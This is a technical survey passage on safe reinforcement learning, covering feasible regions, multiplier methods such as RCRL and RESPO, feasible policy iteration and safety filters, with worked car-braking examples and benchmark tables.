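*Feasibility-guided exploration* searches for the largest set of starting conditions from which one policy can stay safe. These conditions can include the road's grip as well as the car's position and speed. If chance plays no part, a safe run proves that its start is feasible, but an unsafe run doesn't prove that its start is infeasible. The method therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of starts that have ever led to a safe run and results from recent runs. An infeasible start can never produce a safe run,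 so a perfectly trained classifier would never label it feasible.

The method then draws some training starts from the original distribution. Others are starts that the classifier still labels infeasible, included in case the policy can learn to solve them. The rest are starts that the policy should be able to handle but currently handles badly.

So and colleagues report that feasibility-guided exploration achieved over 50 per cent more coverage than the best existing method on difficult starting conditions in a physics simulator. In one task, a hopping robot needed a special recovery move to avoid falling into a gap between two platforms. Feasibility-guided exploration eventually focused a third of its samples on that gap and learned the move, but a competing method did not learn it. Training against an opponent that picked the worst starting conditions solved some hard cases but failed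 on many easy ones.

The true feasible region in these tasks is unknown, so the tests count a start as feasible if any of the methods ever kept it safe. This leaves out any start on which every method failed, even if a better policy could have kept it safe. The exploration also cannot confirm that a start is infeasible, so it may keep sampling infeasible ones.

### Learning from recorded data alone

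In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions itself. This avoids failures during training, but makes it dangerous to take the minimum over actions. The critic's estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the recordings, and a search for the lowest value will favour unsafe actions whose estimates are too low.

FISOR, which Yinan Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the search. Each recorded state gets h = −1 if it has no cost and h = 25 if it has one. The critic then learns from the discounted equation, but replaces the minimum with a *lower expectile* of the values of recorded actions, an average that leans towards the lowest values. The successor method described below weights overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates. If the three recorded actions for a car 25 metres away at 20 metres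 per second had values of −4, −3 and −2, this weighting would give an average of −3.7, close to the minimum of −4.

The result depends on the recordings. If no driver ever braked fully, the method cannot learn that full braking would have saved the car, so it will classify some feasible states as infeasible.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. It is trained to imitate the recorded actions, with weights that increase exponentially with the critics' ratings. These ratings are based on reward in feasible states and on avoiding violations in all others.

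In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) learn the feasible region the same way but replace the policy. They point out that exponential weights magnify the critics' errors, so a few overrated actions can dominate training. Their method, FOCAL, trains a network to compress each recorded action into a short code and rebuild the action from that code. During training, FOCAL shifts the rebuilt action in the direction that improves the relevant critic's score, with a penalty for moving far from the recorded action.

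When the controller runs, FOCAL draws 16 random codes and turns each into a candidate action. The safer the critic rates the current state, the more widely the codes vary. Near the boundary, they cluster around the codes that produce the most typical actions. FOCAL discards candidates that the critic classifies as unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest expected return. If none remain, it takes the least unsafe candidate. On a task in which a simulated car had to reach a goal, the variable spread stayed within the cost limit, while every fixed spread that Keswani and colleagues tried exceeded it.

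They compared both methods on 26 tasks from a standard collection of recordings. The table gives average scores. A return of 0 corresponds to the worst recorded run and 1 to the best, and the cost limit is 1.

| Tasks | FISOR return | FISOR cost | FOCAL return | FOCAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
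| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FISOR and FOCAL were the only methods in the comparison that stayed within the limit on every task. FOCAL had higher returns on the first two groups of tasks, but on the driving tasks its cost was nearly three times FISOR's and its return was about the same. FOCAL was also much faster, taking 1.4 seconds to run a simulated walking task of 1,000 steps, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

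The cost limit applies to the average over episodes. In Safety-Gymnasium it is 10 per episode, so a policy can meet the limit while violating the constraint in every episode. Keswani and colleagues therefore also checked the critic's classifications of individual steps. On three tasks, the critic had classified the action as feasible in between 12.5 and 25.7 per cent of the steps that preceded a violation. The highest rate came from a drone task with episodes of about 200 steps. With h = 25 and γ = 0.99, discounting hides only violations at least 325 steps away, so it cannot explain these errors. Some may come from the critic and others from bad actions that the policy took later.

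To test how much FOCAL depends on recorded failures, they retrained it on the lowest-cost fifth of the runs in three tasks. Costs stayed at zero, but the return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 0.83 to 0.27 for a hopping one, while a third robot's return barely changed. The training runs still included violations, because fewer than 3 per cent of the original runs had none, too few to train on. The experiment therefore does not show what FOCAL would learn from data without failures.

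## How can one policy seek reward inside the region and limit harm outside it?

A learner with an estimate of the safety value function can tell which states are feasible, but it still needs a policy that earns reward in them. The backup policy doesn't fill this role because it is trained only for safety. Some systems switch between a backup policy and a reward-seeking one, as a safety filter does. Other methods train a single policy for both safety and reward.

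Yu and colleagues give this policy a goal that depends on where it starts. From a feasible state, it should maximise the return V(s) while keeping Vₕ(s, π) ≤ 0. From an infeasible state, it should make Vₕ(s, π) as small as possible, and reward no longer counts. As a single problem, this reads:

maximise the average over starting states of V(s) if s is feasible, or −Vₕ(s, π) if it is not,

subject to Vₕ(s, π) ≤ 0 for every feasible starting state

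A car 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second can drive in any way that still lets it stop in time. At the same speed from 15 metres, it will overshoot by at least 6 metres, so the only goal left is to keep the overshoot to that minimum.

The learner does not know in advance which starting states are feasible. It has to find out while the policy is still changing.

### A price on violations in each state

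A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, puts a price on violations. The program trains the policy to minimise

−return + λ × violation

and adjusts λ during training. It raises λ while the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it, though never below zero, while there is room to spare. Methods for constrained Markov decision processes can manage with one multiplier, because they have one constraint on the average cost.

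A statewise constraint needs a multiplier for every state. If the same multiplier applied to the safety value everywhere, making it large enough to stop a car near an obstacle would also reward a car on an open road for adding safety margin it does not need. Feasible Actor-Critic (Ma et al., 2021) limits the discounted cost from each starting state and uses a neural network to represent the multiplier as a function of the state, λ(s).

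The multiplier λ(s) is then zero where the best policy meets the constraint with room to spare, and settles at a finite value where the constraint restricts the policy. If no policy can meet the constraint, the violation persists, so the multiplier grows without bound. Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as infinite in their robot experiments. In one episode, moving blocks were in a simulated robot's way and the multiplier was above 2. The robot turned aside and waited, and the multiplier fell as the blocks moved off, reaching zero once the robot had a clear path to its destination.

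They point out that an estimate of the cost alone cannot show whether a better policy could have avoided a violation. The multiplier is not conclusive either, because it also keeps growing in a feasible state until the learner finds a safe action there.

The table gives the results on two navigation tasks. The other three methods limit only the average cost. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10 per cent of its actions were unsafe.

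| Method | Point-Button return | Dangerous episodes in 100 | Car-Goal return | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |
| TRPO with one multiplier | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |

Feasible Actor-Critic had far fewer dangerous episodes but the lowest return on both tasks. About 6 per cent of its actions were still unsafe.

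Ma and colleagues prove that if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average. The best return under the average constraint therefore cannot be lower than the best return under the statewise constraint. They also prove, under convexity assumptions, that it cannot be higher. If both results hold, the two optimal returns are equal, so the theorem does not show that the stricter constraint improves performance. In practice, better training can still make up for having fewer policies to choose from. On three walking robots with a speed limit, Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses the statewise constraint, earned the highest return of the four methods.

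### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

In 2022, Yu and colleagues combined the statewise multiplier with the safety value function. Their method, *reachability constrained reinforcement learning* (RCRL), minimises the average over starting states of

−V(s) + λ(s)Vₕ(s, π)

This expression does not include the feasible region, so the program can use it without first locating the region. The multipliers separate feasible states from infeasible ones during training.

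Suppose the car is 22 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. If it brakes as hard as it can after the current step, coasting now gives a safety value of 1, half-strength braking gives 0 and full braking gives −1. Suppose half-strength braking also earns 2.5 more return than full braking, and coasting earns 5 more. When λ is 0, coasting has the best score, so the car coasts and the program raises λ. Once λ passes 2.5, full braking has the best score. The safety value is then negative, so the program lowers λ until the car coasts again. Half-strength braking is the right action, but it can at best tie with the other two, when λ is exactly 2.5.

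This back-and-forth is a common weakness of multiplier methods, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has it. It is milder if each further reduction in braking adds less reward. For example, if half-strength braking earned 3.5 more than full braking, it would score best for every λ between 1.5 and 3.5, and training could settle there.

From 15 metres, full braking overshoots by 6 metres, and coasting for a step first overshoots by 8. Suppose that coasting adds 5 to the return, as before. The car switches to full braking once λ passes 2.5, because the penalty for the 2 extra metres then exceeds the extra return. But even full braking violates the constraint, so the program keeps raising λ. Reward matters less and less, as the two-part objective requires, but training would diverge if λ grew forever.

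Yu and colleagues therefore cap the multiplier. They prove that, if the solutions are unique, the resulting policy approaches the solution of the two-part problem as the cap goes to infinity. A low cap would let the policy accept harm in exchange for reward. With a cap of 2, the car in this example would coast and overshoot by 8 metres.

The starting states used in training also matter. If they cover the whole feasible region, the constraint applies to every feasible state, so any policy that satisfies it keeps all of them safe. If training always starts from a narrow range of states, the constraint doesn't restrict what the policy does in feasible states it never reaches from there.

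### Three speeds of learning

RCRL trains its critics, policy and multipliers at the same time. The critics evaluate the current policy, the policy responds to the current multipliers, and the multipliers depend on the violations that remain. Yu and colleagues make the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers most slowly. By the time the multipliers have changed noticeably, the policy has had time to adapt to their old values, and the critics have had time to evaluate that policy.

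With these three time scales, training provably converges to a local optimum. Small changes to such a policy do not improve it, but a very different policy might be better. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, and a wall blocks the path to the left of it. Steering slightly further left does not help, though going round on the right would. Training could settle on a policy that hits the pillar, and the multiplier would then rise to its cap as if the state were infeasible.

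The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and learning rates whose ratios grow without limit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only approximate these conditions. In their drone experiment, the critics' learning rate starts at five times the policy's, but the two are equal by the end. However, the program still updates the policy only every fourth step and the multiplier every twelfth.

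The proof also wrongly assumes that the solution to the discounted safety equation is the true safety value, so even a fully converged learner could classify some infeasible states as feasible.

### RCRL's results and its early violations

The simplest test was a *double integrator*, an object on a line that the controller can push either way. Its position and velocity had to stay between −5 and 5, and its acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. An object moving at speed v needs a distance of v² to stop, so if it is moving toward 5 at speed 2, it must begin braking by position 1. RCRL learned a region that closely matched the one from a numerical solver, while a predictive controller with a barrier constraint found a smaller region.

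In the next test, a drone had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. The circle ran from height 0 to height 2, so the drone could not follow all of it without breaking the constraint. RCRL learned to track the circle closely inside the allowed band and reached zero violations. A method with a single multiplier and one with a fixed penalty earned higher returns but left the band.

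A policy with a barrier constraint also had no violations, but it only moved the drone horizontally because its hand-set parameters kept vertical movement slow. It used h itself as the barrier and let the margin shrink by at most a tenth of its current size per second. In the middle of the band the margin is 0.5, so the drone could move towards either edge at no more than 0.05 metres per second. A policy with a safety index, whose parameters were also set by hand, flew the drone above the band. These results show how much such methods depend on good parameters, but not how well a carefully tuned barrier would have done.

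Every evaluation run started with the drone at rest in a state where it could stay safe by hovering, so the runs tested only the half of the objective that applies to feasible states.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the robots sensed obstacles through lidar, with up to 112 measurements at a time. RCRL had the lowest violation rate and earned similar or higher return than the barrier and safety-index methods.

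These results describe policies at the end of training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL violates the constraint more often early in training, because it explores up to the boundary of the region instead of staying well inside. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this by collecting data only inside a *feasible zone*, a set of state–action pairs that meet the constraint and always lead to a state with another pair in the set. The learner needs a large zone to find a good policy, and the zone's extent depends on an uncertain model of the dynamics.

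### When outcomes depend on chance

RCRL assumes that each action has one definite outcome. If outcomes are random, many states carry some risk of a violation under every policy, so the region of states with no risk could be very small. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a state is safe with φ(s), the probability that the system, starting from s, will ever violate the constraint. φ(s) is 1 if s violates the constraint and otherwise equals the average of φ over the possible next states.

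RESPO weights return by 1 − φ(s) and harm by φ(s), where φ(s) is the probability of violating the constraint from state s even under the safest policy. If that probability is 10 per cent, return has a weight of 0.9 and harm a weight of 0.1. A multiplier still enforces the constraint in the feasible part of the objective.

RESPO also measures harm by the discounted sum of violations instead of the peak. Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres inside a forbidden zone. The peak violation is 0.3 whether it leaves at once or stays forever, so RCRL does not favour leaving. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 30 if the robot stays and at most 1.5 if it leaves within five steps without going deeper. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to the feasible region whenever some policy can. They add that the peak gives the learner little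 feedback, because a safer path with the same peak violation gets the same value.

The learned probability needs a discount for training to converge. In a deterministic system, the discounted probability equals the constraint decay function γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the violation. With γ = 0.99, an unavoidable violation 69 steps ahead gets an estimate of 0.5 instead of 1, so RESPO still gives return a weight of 0.5.

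The probability estimate has its own learning rate, lower than the policy's and higher than the multiplier's. If the rate is too high, the estimate describes the current policy instead of the safest one. If it is too low, the multiplier can become very large while the estimate is still being learned. In tests on two navigation tasks, raising or lowering this rate by a factor of 10 or 100 reduced the reward.

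Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with RCRL and other methods on six simulated tasks. On Point-Button, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. On other tasks RCRL tended towards extremes, with both reward and cost high on one and low on another. Feasible Actor-Critic, this time with a cost limit of zero, was cautious and earned little reward. To find out which change mattered, the researchers added RESPO's probability estimate to RCRL but kept RCRL's peak-based safety value. The costs stayed high, which suggests that using the sum of violations was an important part of RESPO's improvement.

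### Growing the region one policy at a time

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed *feasible policy iteration*, which needs no multiplier. It extends *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between computing the value of the current policy and using that value to choose better actions. Feasible policy iteration adds a third step between these two.

The program first computes the return of the current policy from every state. It then identifies the policy's feasible region, using a function such as the constraint decay function, F, and updates the policy. Inside the region, the new policy picks the action with the highest return among those that keep the next state in the region. Outside it, the new policy picks the action that leads to the lowest F, regardless of reward, which delays the violation as long as possible or avoids it.

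We can apply the update to the coarse version of the braking car, with distances in tenths of a metre. The car's reward in each step is its speed, γ is 0.9, and training starts with a policy that always coasts. The table shows the smallest distance from which each policy is safe.

| Policy | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coast | 0 | none | none | none |
| After one round | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
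| After two rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At first, only stationary cars are safe. The first round makes the car brake wherever this delays the crash under the old policy. At speed 3 with 6 units of room, the car would crash equally soon under the old policy whether it first braked or coasted, so it coasts, because ties go to coasting in this example. In the second round, braking there leads to 3 units of room at speed 2, where the car avoids a crash under the new policy, so it now brakes at speed 3 too. The region now matches the one the deletion method found.

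The return improves in the same rounds. At speed 2 with 5 units of room, the policy after one round brakes immediately and earns 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. This starting state is now inside the policy's region, so in the second round the policy can seek reward there. The car first coasts until it has 3 units of room, which is still in the region, then brakes, earning 2 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 4.61.

### Why the region never shrinks

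From any state in the old region, the new policy takes an action that leads back into that region, so it never leaves and every state there remains safe. Outside the region, it takes an action that leads to a state with the lowest available F. Applying the same comparison at every later step shows that the new policy's F is no higher than the old policy's in any state. A state joins the region when its F falls to zero.

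The argument for the return is similar. In each state of the old region, taking the new action once and then following the old policy earns at least as much as following the old policy throughout. The next state is also in the old region, so the same is true at every later step. Taking the new action every time therefore earns at least as much as the old policy.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the largest gap between F and its optimal value shrinks by at least a factor of γ in each round. So with the constraint decay function, after k rounds the policy avoids violations for at least k steps from every feasible state. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the process reaches the full feasible region and the best return after finitely many rounds.

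### Does the best return need the largest region?

The update can consider only actions that keep the system inside the current region, so a region that is too small may exclude the ones with the highest reward. Yang and colleagues prove that once the region is the largest possible, the best policy inside it is the best safe policy overall. They conclude that optimal return requires the largest region.

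If the program in the coarse car example stopped enlarging the region after one round, the limit at speed 3 would be 7 units. A car with 9 units of room at that speed could not coast, because it would have only 6 units left. The best return inside this region is 7.81. With the full region, the car can coast once before braking, for a return of 8.05.

But the loss does not occur everywhere. With 7 or 8 units of room, the car has to brake immediately whichever region applies, so using the smaller region loses nothing. Yang and colleagues prove that the largest region is sufficient for the best return and that a smaller one can never allow more. Their definition of an optimal policy requires safety and the best return from every feasible state, which only a policy with the largest region can achieve. A designer who cares about only a few starting states may be able to do just as well with a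 smaller region.

### Feasible policy iteration in experiments

The proofs assume exact values for every state, but continuous systems need an approximation. Yang and colleagues use neural networks and treat a state as feasible if its predicted constraint decay value is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a state 230 or more steps from a violation would count as feasible even if the predictions were exact. Inside the region, they add to the policy's objective a penalty that rises steeply as the value approaches 0.1.

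They tested the method on twelve simulated tasks. In four small grid worlds, it quickly reached zero violations and the optimal return, while a multiplier method took longer and oscillated. The program could rule out an action as soon as it identified the action as unsafe, whereas the multiplier first had to grow large enough to outweigh the reward.

The next table covers four control tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a violation, then a return score in brackets. A score of 0 matches a predictive controller with a long horizon, and −1 matches random actions. Every run began in a feasible state. The figures are averages over three training runs.

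| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% (−0.01) | 0% (−0.25) | 0% (−0.10) | 0% (−0.03) |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4% (0.17) | 100% (−17.56) | 0% (−0.04) | 0% (−0.06) |
| SAC with one multiplier | 0% (−0.20) | 0% (−0.22) | 0% (−0.59) | 9% (−5.81) |
| PPO with one multiplier | 3% (−1.54) | 9% (−0.36) | 3% (−0.62) | 100% (−94.34) |
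| SAC with a barrier | 4% (−0.07) | 0% (−3.84) | 9% (−1.34) | 31% (−28.43) |

Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations on any of the four tasks, though constrained policy optimization had a slightly higher return on the pendulum, also without violations. On four other tasks, which involved robot navigation, feasible policy iteration kept violations near zero, and its return was about the same as the other methods' or higher. None of the comparisons included RCRL.

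### Regions that lead to a goal

Many feasible states are useless for a robot that has to get somewhere. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, restrict the search to states from which the policy can safely reach a goal. They replace F with a function that has three cases:

- γᴺ if the policy reaches the goal after N steps without violating the constraint first;
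- −γᴺ if it violates the constraint after N steps, before reaching the goal;
- 0 if it never does either.

The program now maximises this function outside the region, which consists of the states where the function is positive. The region can grow backwards from the goal, so the learner gets useful information sooner. On the car-following task, the goal-based method had identified a region by 5,000 training iterations, while ordinary feasible policy iteration did not produce one until 75,000. For the drone, the figures were 5,000 and 150,000.

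The proof that this region keeps growing assumes each new policy reaches the goal at least as quickly as the last. Without that assumption, a robot could stay in the region and collect reward without ever arriving. The function also counts only violations before arrival, so the goal has to be a place where the system can remain safe. A car that passes its goal at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from a wall, would have a positive value just before the goal and crash soon after it. Tasks such as car following have no natural goal, so the designer has to invent one, and Qin and colleagues report that performance depends on this choice.

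### How the methods compare

In theory, feasible policy iteration is more stable than RCRL. If each round is computed exactly, the new policy is at least as safe as the last and earns at least as much reward inside the old region, and the process ends at the global optimum. RCRL is proven to reach only a local optimum at the end of training, and its policies may get worse along the way.

Both proofs assume a finite, deterministic system. RESPO's proof allows randomness but still requires a finite system and guarantees only a local optimum. None of these guarantees covers the neural networks used in the experiments. If a network overestimated the region, feasible policy iteration would pursue reward in a state where it should limit harm. The method may also collect little reward early in training, because it doesn't pursue reward until it has found a region. In Qin and colleagues' car-following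 test, finding one took tens of thousands of iterations.

Qin and colleagues also compared the training times of the two approaches on navigation tasks, using a version of RCRL built on the same base algorithm, SAC. The table gives the time each method took to converge, in thousands of seconds.

| Method | PointGoal | PointPush | CarGoal | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-based feasible policy iteration | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
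| Feasible policy iteration | 6.2 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| RCRL with SAC | 4.8 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| SAC with one multiplier | 7.3 | 15.2 | 5.5 | 30.0 |

RCRL reached zero violations and was faster than feasible policy iteration on three of these four tasks, although Yang and colleagues argue that multiplier methods like it converge slowly because they add another loop to training. The goal-based method was fastest on all four.

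The multiplier methods did less well in more recent comparisons. *FAITH*, from October 2026, reports that RCRL's performance was unstable in its simulations. A month later, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) tested RCRL and RESPO on a grid world and a car navigation task. Both reached the goal less often than the paper's new method and had a high probability of violation, while the new method had none. Moves in the grid world sometimes went astray at random, which RESPO's theory allows for but RCRL's does not. In each comparison, the researchers were testing their own method against older ones.

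## Does keeping a learner inside the feasible region lower its performance?

RCRL, feasible policy iteration and similar methods train one policy to pursue both reward and safety. A *safety filter* separates the two jobs. A task policy proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the system could still stay safe after taking it. If so, the filter passes the action on unchanged. If not, it substitutes a safe action, which may come from a backup policy or may be the safe action closest to the proposal (*projection*).

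Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that, with an ideal filter, a learner can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. Many researchers have expected filters to limit a learner's performance.

### The price of the constraint and the price of the filter

No safe controller is guaranteed to match the best return available without a constraint. When the car started 12 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second, crashing earned 19 and stopping in time earned 14.5. The constraint therefore lowers the return by 4.5, with or without a filter. The dispute is about whether a filter lowers it further, so a filtered controller should be compared with the best policy that never violates the constraint.

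An experiment by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, shows both kinds of loss. They trained a simulated quadrotor drone to follow a figure-eight for five seconds. Perfect tracking would earn a return of 250 but break the constraint, because the allowed space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure. They trained some policies without a filter, either with or without a penalty for violations. For the others, they used a filter during training, started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe, and penalised each correction. The table shows how the policies performed when tested with and without the filter.

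| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

Adding the filter to the first policy cut its return from 222 to 200. Training with the filter recovered 14 of those 22 points. The constraint itself may account for the other 8, since a drone without a filter could leave the allowed space. Filtered training had an advantage of only 4 points over the second policy, which is small compared with the spread of about 14 points between runs.

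The third policy did well only with its filter. Raising the correction penalty to 10 made the return the same with and without the filter, but the drone still violated constraints without the filter.

### Why a filter added afterwards does harm

One cause of lower performance is *chattering*, in which the controller keeps steering the system toward the boundary and the filter keeps steering it back. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes how the input then jumps between the controller's action and the filter's correction.

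This can happen with the balanced pole. If its lean is x, its lean at the next step is x′ = 2x + u, where the correction u is between −1 and 1. The feasible region runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the task policy saves energy by never correcting the lean, and the filter applies a full correction whenever doing nothing would take the pole out of the region. From a lean of 0.2, the pole drifts to 0.4 and then 0.8. The filter pushes it back to 0.6 and then 0.2. This cycle repeats forever, with a full correction on half of the steps. A policy trained with the filter could learn to correct by 0.4 at the start, which would bring the pole upright and make further corrections unnecessary.

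Chattering can also invalidate the filter's guarantee, which depends on a model of the system and a bound on the model's error. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* warns that the model and the bound may not hold for inputs that change so quickly.

Projection can go wrong even in a single step. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that the safe action closest to the best action need not be the best safe action. Suppose a robot has two motors with settings u and w, and its return falls short of the ideal by

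(u − 2)² + (u + w − 2)²

The best settings are u = 2 and w = 0. If only settings with u ≤ 1 are safe, projection lowers u to 1 and leaves w at 0, for a shortfall of 2. With u = 1 and w = 1, the shortfall would be only 1, because the second motor would make up for the first. For learners that choose actions from a table or network of values, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the best value instead of projecting. They expect the reward lost to projection to depend on the problem, but they do not measure it.

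Other learners adjust the policy's parameters in the direction the critic predicts will raise the return, and the filter can bias this adjustment. Suppose a parameter raises u and lowers w by equal amounts, and the policy currently proposes u = 2 and w = 0, but the filter limits u to 1, so the robot runs with u = 1 and w = 0. At those settings, the critic predicts that raising u would improve the return at a rate of 4 and that lowering w would reduce it at a rate of 2, so the parameter seems worth increasing. But the filter would still hold u at 1, so increasing the parameter would only lower w, which reduces the return.

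Gros and colleagues correct this by multiplying the policy's gradient by a matrix that removes the blocked direction, which here leaves only the effect on w. The correction is simpler for policies that pick actions at random, because the learner only has to credit each outcome to the action the policy proposed rather than the one the system carried out. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store their training data this way.

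### A perfect filter

All these problems arise when the learner doesn't account for the filter. Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment, so its effects are part of the dynamics the learner trains on, like those of gravity or friction.

They begin with a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, in which the policy has to maximise its expected return subject to

Pr[h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t] = 1

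From a state in the feasible region Ω*, an action is safe if every next state that could follow also lies in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ takes the state and the proposed action, and meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is;
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

When the car is 22 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, a perfect filter allows any braking at half strength or more and replaces anything gentler. It may substitute half braking or full braking, since the definition requires only that the replacement be safe.

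The *filtered process* is the same system with the filter built in. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the reward and the next state are those that φ(s, a) produces. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train in this process without any information about the filter.

The theorem has four groups of assumptions:

- The state and action spaces, the dynamics and the reward satisfy standard technical conditions that make expected returns well defined, and Ω* is closed and contains at least one state.
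- Every training episode starts in Ω*.
- The dynamics and the reward do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, does not change over time and satisfies the same kind of technical condition as the dynamics.

Oh and colleagues draw three conclusions from these. First, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learner does. Second, an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered one, provided its other requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold. Third, the best policy in the filtered process, run through the same filter, achieves as high a return as the best safe policy in the original process.

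### Why the two best returns are equal

The last conclusion follows from two observations.

First, a policy that is safe from every state in Ω* selects only safe actions there. A perfect filter leaves those actions unchanged, so the policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The best return in the filtered process is therefore at least as high as the best return of any such safe policy.

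Second, the filter ensures that every action reaching the system is safe, whatever the policy. Any policy combined with the filter is therefore a safe policy in the original process, and it has the same return there as the policy alone has in the filtered process. This means the best filtered return cannot be higher than the best safe return. Together with the first point, this shows that the two are equal.

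Oh and colleagues make the same argument using Bellman equations. In the filtered process, the learner maximises over all proposals after the filter has acted on them. In the original process, it maximises over the safe actions. The filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so the two equations are identical, and discounting ensures they have only one solution.

The theorem also covers near-optimal policies. If a policy comes within 0.1 of the best return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together come within 0.1 of the best safe return.

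This resolves the difficulty with the two motors. A learner in the filtered process finds that proposing u = 2 and w = 0 gives a shortfall of 2 after projection, while proposing u = 1 and w = 1 gives a shortfall of 1, so it prefers the second. The filter's choice of replacement no longer limits the final result, because the best policy never needs a replacement. A poor replacement can still reduce reward during training.

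*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games between two robots. Suppose both players train with perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Even without the filters, neither player could then gain by switching to another safe policy, because a perfect filter leaves safe policies unchanged and the same switch would have gained in the filtered game. The result does not cover an opponent that takes risks. In simulated matches between four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field, the filtered policies had higher win rates than those from eight other safe learning methods.

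### What a smaller region costs

The same two observations apply to any controlled invariant set, not only the largest. If a filter allows exactly the actions that keep the state in a smaller set, the learner can reach the best return available within that set. But a smaller set may exclude the actions that give the highest return, as in feasible policy iteration.

Suppose the designer of the car's filter assumes the brakes can slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, when they can slow it by 10. At 20 metres per second, the filter then intervenes 41 metres from the obstacle instead of 21. The reward is the distance covered in each step, with γ = 0.99, and the car starts at 41 metres. With the full region, the best policy coasts for one second, brakes fully for two, and stops at the obstacle with a return of 37.0. With the smaller region, the car has to brake at half strength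 from the start. It takes four seconds to cover the same distance, one second longer, and its return is 36.1, about 2 per cent lower.

On another task the learner could lose all of its reward. Suppose the car earns reward only by passing a marker 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The real brakes could stop it from there with 9 metres to spare, but the filter would allow only about 17 metres per second at that point, so the car could never earn the reward, however long it trained. If the road may be icy, though, the smaller region is the correct one, and giving up the reward is part of satisfying the constraint.

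Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had to use a more cautious filter on a real drone than in simulation, because their model was less accurate there. Training with the filter raised the return by 20 per cent on the real drone and about 7 per cent in simulation, compared with training with neither a filter nor a violation penalty. They suggest that a more cautious filter changes the system's behaviour more, so a policy trained without the filter is worse prepared for it. The two gains are only loosely comparable, since the real drone also flew a simpler path. Compared with a policy trained with a violation penalty, the gain on the real drone was only 1.5 per cent.

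### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In both, a small two-wheeled car moves inside a walled square. In Goal, it has to reach a fixed target without touching any of four pillars. In Circle, it gets a higher reward the faster it drives around a circle and the closer it stays to the circle's line. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

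Each task policy was trained with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm under one of two filters. Both filters used the same backup policy and safety value function, which were also learned with reinforcement learning.

The *value-based* filter looks up the learned safety value and switches to the backup policy if the value is too close to the boundary. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action only if the car almost stops without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so a successful simulation proves that a safe continuation exists even if the learned value function is wrong.

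For comparison, Oh and colleagues trained one policy with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the average cost, and another with SAC and no filter. When training the SAC policy, they ended the episode at any violation, which discourages violations because the car can receive no further reward.

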